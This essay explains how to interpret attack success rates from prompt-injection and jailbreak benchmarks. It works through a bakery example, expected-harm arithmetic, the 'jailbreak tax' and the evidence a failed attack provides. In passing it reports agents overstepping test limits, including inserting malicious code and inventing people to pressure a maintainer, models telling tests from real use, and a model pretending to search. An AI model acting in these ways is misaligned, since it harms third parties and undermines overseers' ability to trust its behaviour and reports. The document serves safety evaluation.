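Developers often change their tests between releases, so figures from two system cards may not be comparable even when the tests share a name. Opus 4.5 with extended thinking and no safeguards resisted every Shade attack in the computer-use test, even with 200 attempts per scenario. A few months later, VentureBeat reported that attacks on its successor, Opus 4.6, succeeded 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts in a similar setting.

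Opus 4.6 could be much weaker than Opus 4.5, but at least part of the change more likely comes from a stronger attacker. After Opus 4.5 got a perfect score, Anthropic announced it would develop stronger adaptive attacks. Running the newer attacker against Opus 4.5 would separate the two explanations. Anthropic's July card allows this kind of comparison by listing results for older and newer models side by side.

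The browser test changed in almost every respect. In 2025, an adaptive attacker had 100 attempts per environment, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged which attacks had succeeded. Anthropic found that this judge rarely missed a successful attack but could count a failed one as a success. In the July card, professional red-teamers supplied the attacks and had ten attempts per environment, and a program checked the results. The difference between 8.0% for Opus 4.5 and 3.7% for Opus 5 therefore doesn't measure how much the model improved.

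A hosted model can also change after a ranking appears, even if its name stays the same. VentureBeat reports that attack success rates on GPT-5 fell from 89% to below 1% within two weeks as OpenAI patched it. Unless the testers also tried new attacks, the lower figure may show only that OpenAI had blocked the ones they used at first.

New releases also make rankings out of date. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 appeared in September, two months after the one for Opus 5. Anthropic reports that the new model did about as well as Opus 5 or better in every prompt-injection test in the card, so the older results are still a rough guide to it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed in November, and by then Google had moved on to Gemini 4. A ranking from July can't show how these newer models compare with one another.

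A developer can't change a copy of a model's weights that someone has already downloaded, so a researcher can still run the version of R1-0528 that CAISI tested and try a stronger attack on it. Researchers can retest a hosted model only while the company keeps the old version available, so a published attack success rate should come with the exact version and the date of the test.

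## When a higher attack success rate means a less safe model

Suppose the bakery's owner has ruled out every problem covered so far, and the true attack success rates are 40% for model A and 65% for model B. Then model A is harder to break under this threat model. Which model is safer to use also depends on how many people attack, what the bakery's other safeguards catch, how much damage each leak does, and how much harm each model does when nobody attacks it.

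### An example in which the ranking reverses

A rough estimate of the harm a model does in a year is

expected harm = *N* × *a* × *e* × *s* + *h*,

where *N* is the number of goals that attackers pursue, *a* is the attack success rate, *e* is the share of successful attacks that get past safeguards outside the model, *s* is the average harm from each of those, and *h* is the harm that happens without an attacker.

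Suppose the bakery adds a filter that blocks any reply closely matching a recipe card. Model B copies recipes word for word, so the filter catches most of its leaks. Model A paraphrases them, so the filter misses half of its leaks. A's leaks also include the recipe for the best-selling cake more often. Both models sometimes give ordinary customers wrong advice about allergens, B more often than A.

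| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Recipes that attackers go after in a year, *N* | 20 | 20 |
| Attack success rate, *a* | 40% | 65% |
| Share of leaks the filter misses, *e* | 50% | 20% |
| Average loss per leaked recipe, *s* | $1,500 | $1,000 |
| Expected loss from attacks | $6,000 | $2,600 |
| Loss from wrong advice, *h* | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Total | $7,000 | $4,600 |

Model B has the higher attack success rate but the lower expected harm. Without the filter, the totals would be $13,000 for A and $15,000 for B, and A would be the better choice.

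In general, attacks on B do less harm than attacks on A whenever

*a*(B) / *a*(A) < [*e*(A) × *s*(A)] / [*e*(B) × *s*(B)].

Here the left side is about 1.6 and the right side is 3.75. If B's attack success rate had been more than 3.75 times A's, B would have been less safe than A despite the filter and the less harmful leaks.

### How common and how severe the harm is

Most safety benchmarks leave these other factors out. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify the levels. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) also found that benchmarks for agents rarely weight results by severity.

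Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying a model's failure rate by how often people make that kind of request. Anthropic's older Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of test requests about self-harm and 15.2% of those for sexual content, a sevenfold difference. In a public collection of real conversations, requests for sexual content were also about 120 times as common. By the formula, failures on sexual content would therefore be about 800 times as frequent in use. (The paper prints a smaller figure for sexual content, which doesn't follow from its own formula.)

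They also estimate how much money a model's failures could cost. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo failed on 0.6% of a benchmark's copyright requests. If a service handles 3.6 million queries a year, 1% of them are attempts of this kind, 0.2% of infringements lead to legal action, and a typical award is about $31,600, the expected liability is about $14,000 a year. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, but doubling the number of queries raises it exactly as much as doubling the model's failure rate.

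The same researchers give an example of a reversal in which nobody attacks. They tested how chatbots respond to simulated American teenagers and combined the results with estimates of severity and use. In scenarios about suicide attempts, Claude Sonnet 5 gave inadequate replies 12.5% of the time and Gemini 3.6 Flash 9.7%. Sonnet's estimated total burden of potential harm was nevertheless about a seventh of Gemini's, mostly because far fewer teenagers use it. (Gemini's estimated number of conversations is nearly twice what its share of users implies, so the true ratio may be closer to a quarter.)

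That total matters to a public health agency. The bakery's owner will have the same customers whichever model answers them, so the owner should instead compare the harm per conversation, which is each model's burden divided by its number of conversations. This is 0.52 for Sonnet and 0.55 for Gemini, so the two are practically equal. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest total burden of the three models but the smallest per conversation, at 0.34.

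The number of attacks is hard to estimate. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 British adults who used chatbots at least weekly. About a quarter had tried to get a chatbot to produce something it had refused, often out of curiosity, for fun or to find information. Most of these people probably wouldn't do much harm if they succeeded. Attackers who could do serious harm are presumably much rarer, and a survey of this size would be unlikely to find them.

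### Whether a successful attack yields a useful answer

A jailbroken model may comply and still give a wrong answer. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss of quality using questions with known answers. They made models refuse harmless questions about mathematics and biology, jailbroke the models, and marked the answers. Their *jailbreak tax* is

(original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / original accuracy,

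where the accuracy after the jailbreak counts only the questions that the model answered.

Some attacks lower the model's accuracy by almost nothing, while others lower its accuracy in mathematics by up to 92%. An attack's success rate had no clear relationship to how much it lowered accuracy. For example, two attacks on Claude 3.5 Haiku got answers more than 99% of the time, but attacks on that model lowered its accuracy by up to 26%.

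In these tests, the largest Llama 3.1 model lost about as much accuracy as smaller ones. Among newer models, the more capable ones seem to lose less. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Claude models. On average, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost 7.7%. Many of the jailbreaks disguise the request in a code, and the more capable models were better at decoding it.

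The more capable model can therefore be the more dangerous one even if attacks on it succeed less often. Suppose that A normally answers 80% of technical questions correctly and loses 8% of that accuracy when jailbroken, while B answers 50% correctly and loses 33%. With the attack success rates of 40% and 65%, an attacker gets correct answers to

0.40 × 0.80 × 0.92 = 29% of harmful questions from A and

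0.65 × 0.50 × 0.67 = 22% from B.

Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, tested only Anthropic models, and they used multiple-choice biology questions as a stand-in for harmful tasks. Jailbreaks may reduce performance more on longer tasks. On an agentic task in a preliminary experiment, a few of the jailbreaks reduced performance by an average of 40% in a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training.

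The study also shows why the factors in the expected-harm formula can't be estimated separately. Most of the jailbreaks rarely got past Anthropic's external filter. But the strongest one got past it 92 to 100% of the time, depending on the model, and reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2%. A filter that stops most successful attacks may let through the ones that give attackers the best answers.

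### Harm without an attacker

Agents can do harm that nobody asked for. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI attacked real people and organisations while the UK AI Security Institute was testing them. According to China's state news agency Xinhua (新华社, *部分美国AI模型在测试中被发现持续实施有害行为*), the institute gave seven models a cybersecurity challenge and ran it 122 times. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 actions clearly outside the limits of the test. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press a real maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

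Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. On the previous section's benchmark of planted instructions, Mythos 5 had an attack success rate of 2.6%, compared with 20.0% for Sol. The model that better resists other people's malicious instructions may therefore overstep more often on its own. The counts are weak evidence of this, because a few runs produced all the actions and the counts are comparable only if both models had similar numbers of runs. The institute had also switched off some of the developers' safeguards and deliberately given the agents internet access, and it found no real-world damage.

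Another such case occurred that July, when OpenAI's internal agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #79*).

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared how the same 18 models ranked on three safety benchmarks. One measures whether an agent carries out harmful tasks, another whether it follows planted instructions, and the third whether it recognises unsafe behaviour in records of other agents. The rankings differed widely. Llama-3.1-8B had the best score on harmful tasks and the second worst on planted instructions. This may be partly because the harmful-task benchmark counts a failed attempt as safe, so an incompetent model can score well.

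Wang and colleagues then compared the harmful-task scores with two other tests, adjusting for the models' general knowledge. The rank correlation was 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks and 0.13 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. The strong correlation with jailbreak resistance is unsurprising, since both tests measure compliance with harmful requests. The correlation with blackmail and leaks is uncertain because it comes from 19 models, but it gives no reason to assume that a model that resists jailbreaks will behave well when nobody attacks it.

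### What a failed attack shows

Even for the part of safety that concerns attackers, a success rate is informative only if the attack works more often on unsafe models than on safe ones. Kaur turns this into a calculation. Let *q*₁ be the probability that an attack succeeds on an unsafe model, and *q*₀ the probability that it succeeds on an acceptably safe one. After a failed attack, the odds that the model is unsafe are multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*

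Λ = (1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀).

The closer the ratio Λ is to 1, the less evidence a failed attack provides. Kaur measures this evidence in bits, as the absolute value of log₂ Λ, so one bit halves the odds. If independent attacks all fail, their ratios multiply and their bits add.

| *q*₁ | *q*₀ | Failed attacks | Λ | Evidence | Chance that the model is unsafe, if it was 50% before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
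| 0.90 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.11 | 3.17 bits | 10% |
| 0.90 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.58 bits | 40% |
| 0.90 | 0.85 | 5 | 0.13 | 2.92 bits | 12% |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | Any number | 1 | 0 bits | 50% |

All of these attacks succeed on 90% of unsafe models. The first succeeds so much less often on safe models that one failure is stronger evidence of safety than five failures of the second. An attack that works equally well on safe and unsafe models gives no evidence, however often the tester repeats it. A success multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by *q*₁/*q*₀, which raises them ninefold for the first attack but by only 6% for the second.

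Kaur chose these numbers as illustrations. To estimate *q*₁, a tester needs a model already known to be unsafe. The bakery's owner could use one with no instruction to keep recipes secret. Estimating *q*₀ is harder because it requires a model already known to be safe enough. If the tester knows only an upper bound on *q*₀, using that bound gives the least evidence that a failure could provide.

In an adaptive attack, the whole sequence of messages counts as one trial. If a tester sends model A a hundred messages, adjusting each to the last reply, counting them as a hundred trials would greatly overstate the evidence. A second trial requires starting again with another tester or seed. The evidence is also weaker if the model behaves better when it recognises a test, because the attack is then less likely to expose it than results from the reference model suggested.

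### Rates near 0% or 100%

The same reasoning explains why an attack that nearly always succeeds can't rank models. Suppose it gets 99% of recipes from safe models and 99.9% from unsafe ones. A failure would be good evidence of safety, since it is ten times as likely on a safe model. But failures are rare, and each success gives only about 0.01 bits of evidence. With 100 recipes, the tester would typically see scores of 99% and 100%, and chance could easily reverse their order.

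Attack success rates near zero make it hard to tell which of two models is safer. A success would be informative, but the attack rarely produces one. If every attempt fails on both models, they may be equally safe, or one may be far easier to break with a stronger attack.

Wang and colleagues had this problem in their jailbreak test. With a single well-known template, 11 of 22 models refused every request, so the test could not distinguish between those 11. When the researchers averaged over three templates, no model had a perfect score, and the correlation with the harmful-task benchmark rose from 0.50 to 0.72. The bakery's tester could similarly use a stronger attack or allow more messages, as long as the change applies to both models and still fits the threat model.

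### Clean tests and rare harms

A test that finds no harm can be strong evidence of safety or almost none, depending on how rare the harm is. Kaur calculates this for 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench benchmark. In each row below, the test has to distinguish an unsafe model from one that does harm half as often.

| Harm rate if unsafe | Harm rate if safe | Λ after 520 clean trials | Evidence |
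|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.07 | 3.78 bits |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.77 | 0.38 bits |

At a harm rate of 1%, an unsafe model would produce about five harmful replies in 520, so getting none is surprising. If the model was thought equally likely to be safe or unsafe before the test, the chance that it is unsafe falls to about 7%. At a harm rate of 0.1%, an unsafe model would pass the test 59% of the time, so the chance that it is unsafe falls only to about 43%.

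To reduce the odds that a model is unsafe tenfold, a tester needs 458 clean trials at a harm rate of 1%, 4,602 at 0.1% and 46,049 at 0.01%. Benchmarks can therefore give good evidence about common harms, but they would have to be enormous to give good evidence about rare catastrophes. Kaur argues that it is more efficient to find attacks that separate safe from unsafe models. If an attack campaign has a 0.9 probability of succeeding against an unsafe model and 0.1 against a safe one, a single failed campaign gives as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%.

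Ranking two models takes more data than showing that one rarely does harm. If one model does harm 1% of the time and another 0.5%, a tester needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 520 prompts per model, the chance is only 23%.

These calculations assume that the trials are independent and that the scoring rule stays fixed. But benchmark prompts often come in clusters with similar wording. With ten prompts per cluster and a correlation of 0.1 between results in the same cluster, the 520 prompts give about as much information as 274 independent ones. If the scoring rule changes to count borderline replies as harmful too, the same model gets a higher harm rate, which changes how many trials the tester needs.

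### Whether test results predict behaviour in use

There is little direct evidence on whether models with higher attack success rates go on to cause more incidents. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks and found a gap between the benchmarks' intended uses and how much they help in evaluating deployed systems.

The closest quantitative evidence comes from OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), which compared two ways of predicting how often a new model would misbehave in ChatGPT. One was OpenAI's usual test, a set of real prompts chosen because they had made earlier models misbehave. The other took a representative sample of past conversations and had the new model write the next reply. After each release, the researchers checked the predictions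 against real conversations, about 1.3 million in all.

Some kinds of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less frequent from one model to the next. For these, the difficult prompts correctly predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, hardly better than chance, while the simulated conversations did so 92% of the time.

One reason may be that models can tell when they are being tested. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from each group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of those from real conversations. The difficult prompts are also unusual by design, so a model can improve on them without improving on the requests people normally make.

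For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as before. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies of the model using its browser as a calculator while pretending to search, but the real figure was 35.2. It is also poorly suited to predicting rare disasters, since a failure that happens once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a sample of one million.

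This evidence shows that results on adversarially chosen prompts can be a poor guide to how a model treats ordinary users. Attack success rates might still predict misuse, which this evidence doesn't test. The difficult prompts were a fixed set with no live attacker, and the outcome was misbehaviour in mostly ordinary conversations.

Outsiders can run a version of the simulation with public conversations. Using a collection from 2023 and 2024, Williams and colleagues were right 64% of the time when they predicted which of two models would misbehave more. OpenAI's private data allow much more accurate predictions, but public data could help compare models from different companies, which rarely share their users' conversations.

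### When a large gap should decide the choice

If a system reads messages from strangers and holds something worth stealing, a much lower attack success rate is still a good reason to prefer a model. Many of the factors that could reverse the ranking come from the deployment, so they are the same for both models. A bakery, for example, has the same rivals and secrets, and usually the same filter, whichever model it chooses.

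In the prompt-injection competition, attacks succeeded 17 times as often against Gemini 2.5 Pro as against Claude Opus 4.5. If both models faced the same number of attacks, Gemini could do less harm than Opus only if each successful attack on it did less than a seventeenth of the damage, or if Opus did much more harm without an attacker. Either is possible, but someone choosing Gemini on those grounds should have evidence for it. It would take far less to outweigh a gap between success rates of 40% and 65%, as the example with the filter showed.

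The competition's design also makes its largest gaps between models more convincing. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain that participants saw randomly assigned names instead of the models' real ones, so they couldn't pick a famous target. Most models faced between 130 and 160 different attackers, and the number of attackers was not clearly related to the attack success rate. Successful attacks on each model also accumulated at a fairly steady pace throughout the competition.

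Some evidence suggests that robustness to planted instructions is partly a general trait. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), attacks that worked on GPT-5, the most robust model tested, also worked on the other models 82.5% of the time on average. Attacks that worked on DeepSeek-R1, a weaker model, did so only 39.1% of the time. If attacks that break the strongest model usually break the rest, the ranking shouldn't depend much on which attack the tester picks. But Jain and colleagues found that attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.6 rarely worked on GPT-5.4 or Gemini. A buyer should therefore look for a gap that persists across several kinds of attack.

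The gap is more useful for choosing a model than for predicting how often attacks will succeed in practice. Participants could see the conversation leading up to the attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Real attackers often lack this information. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single planted message. Even the better model needs other protection, because a persistent attacker can make many attempts.

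If the bakery's agent reads email from anyone and can send customers' addresses, the owner should choose Opus 4.5 over Gemini 2.5 Pro unless there is good evidence that Opus does more harm in other ways. If the agent only drafts menus from the owner's own notes, almost nobody can attack it, and the owner should care more about which model lists allergens correctly.
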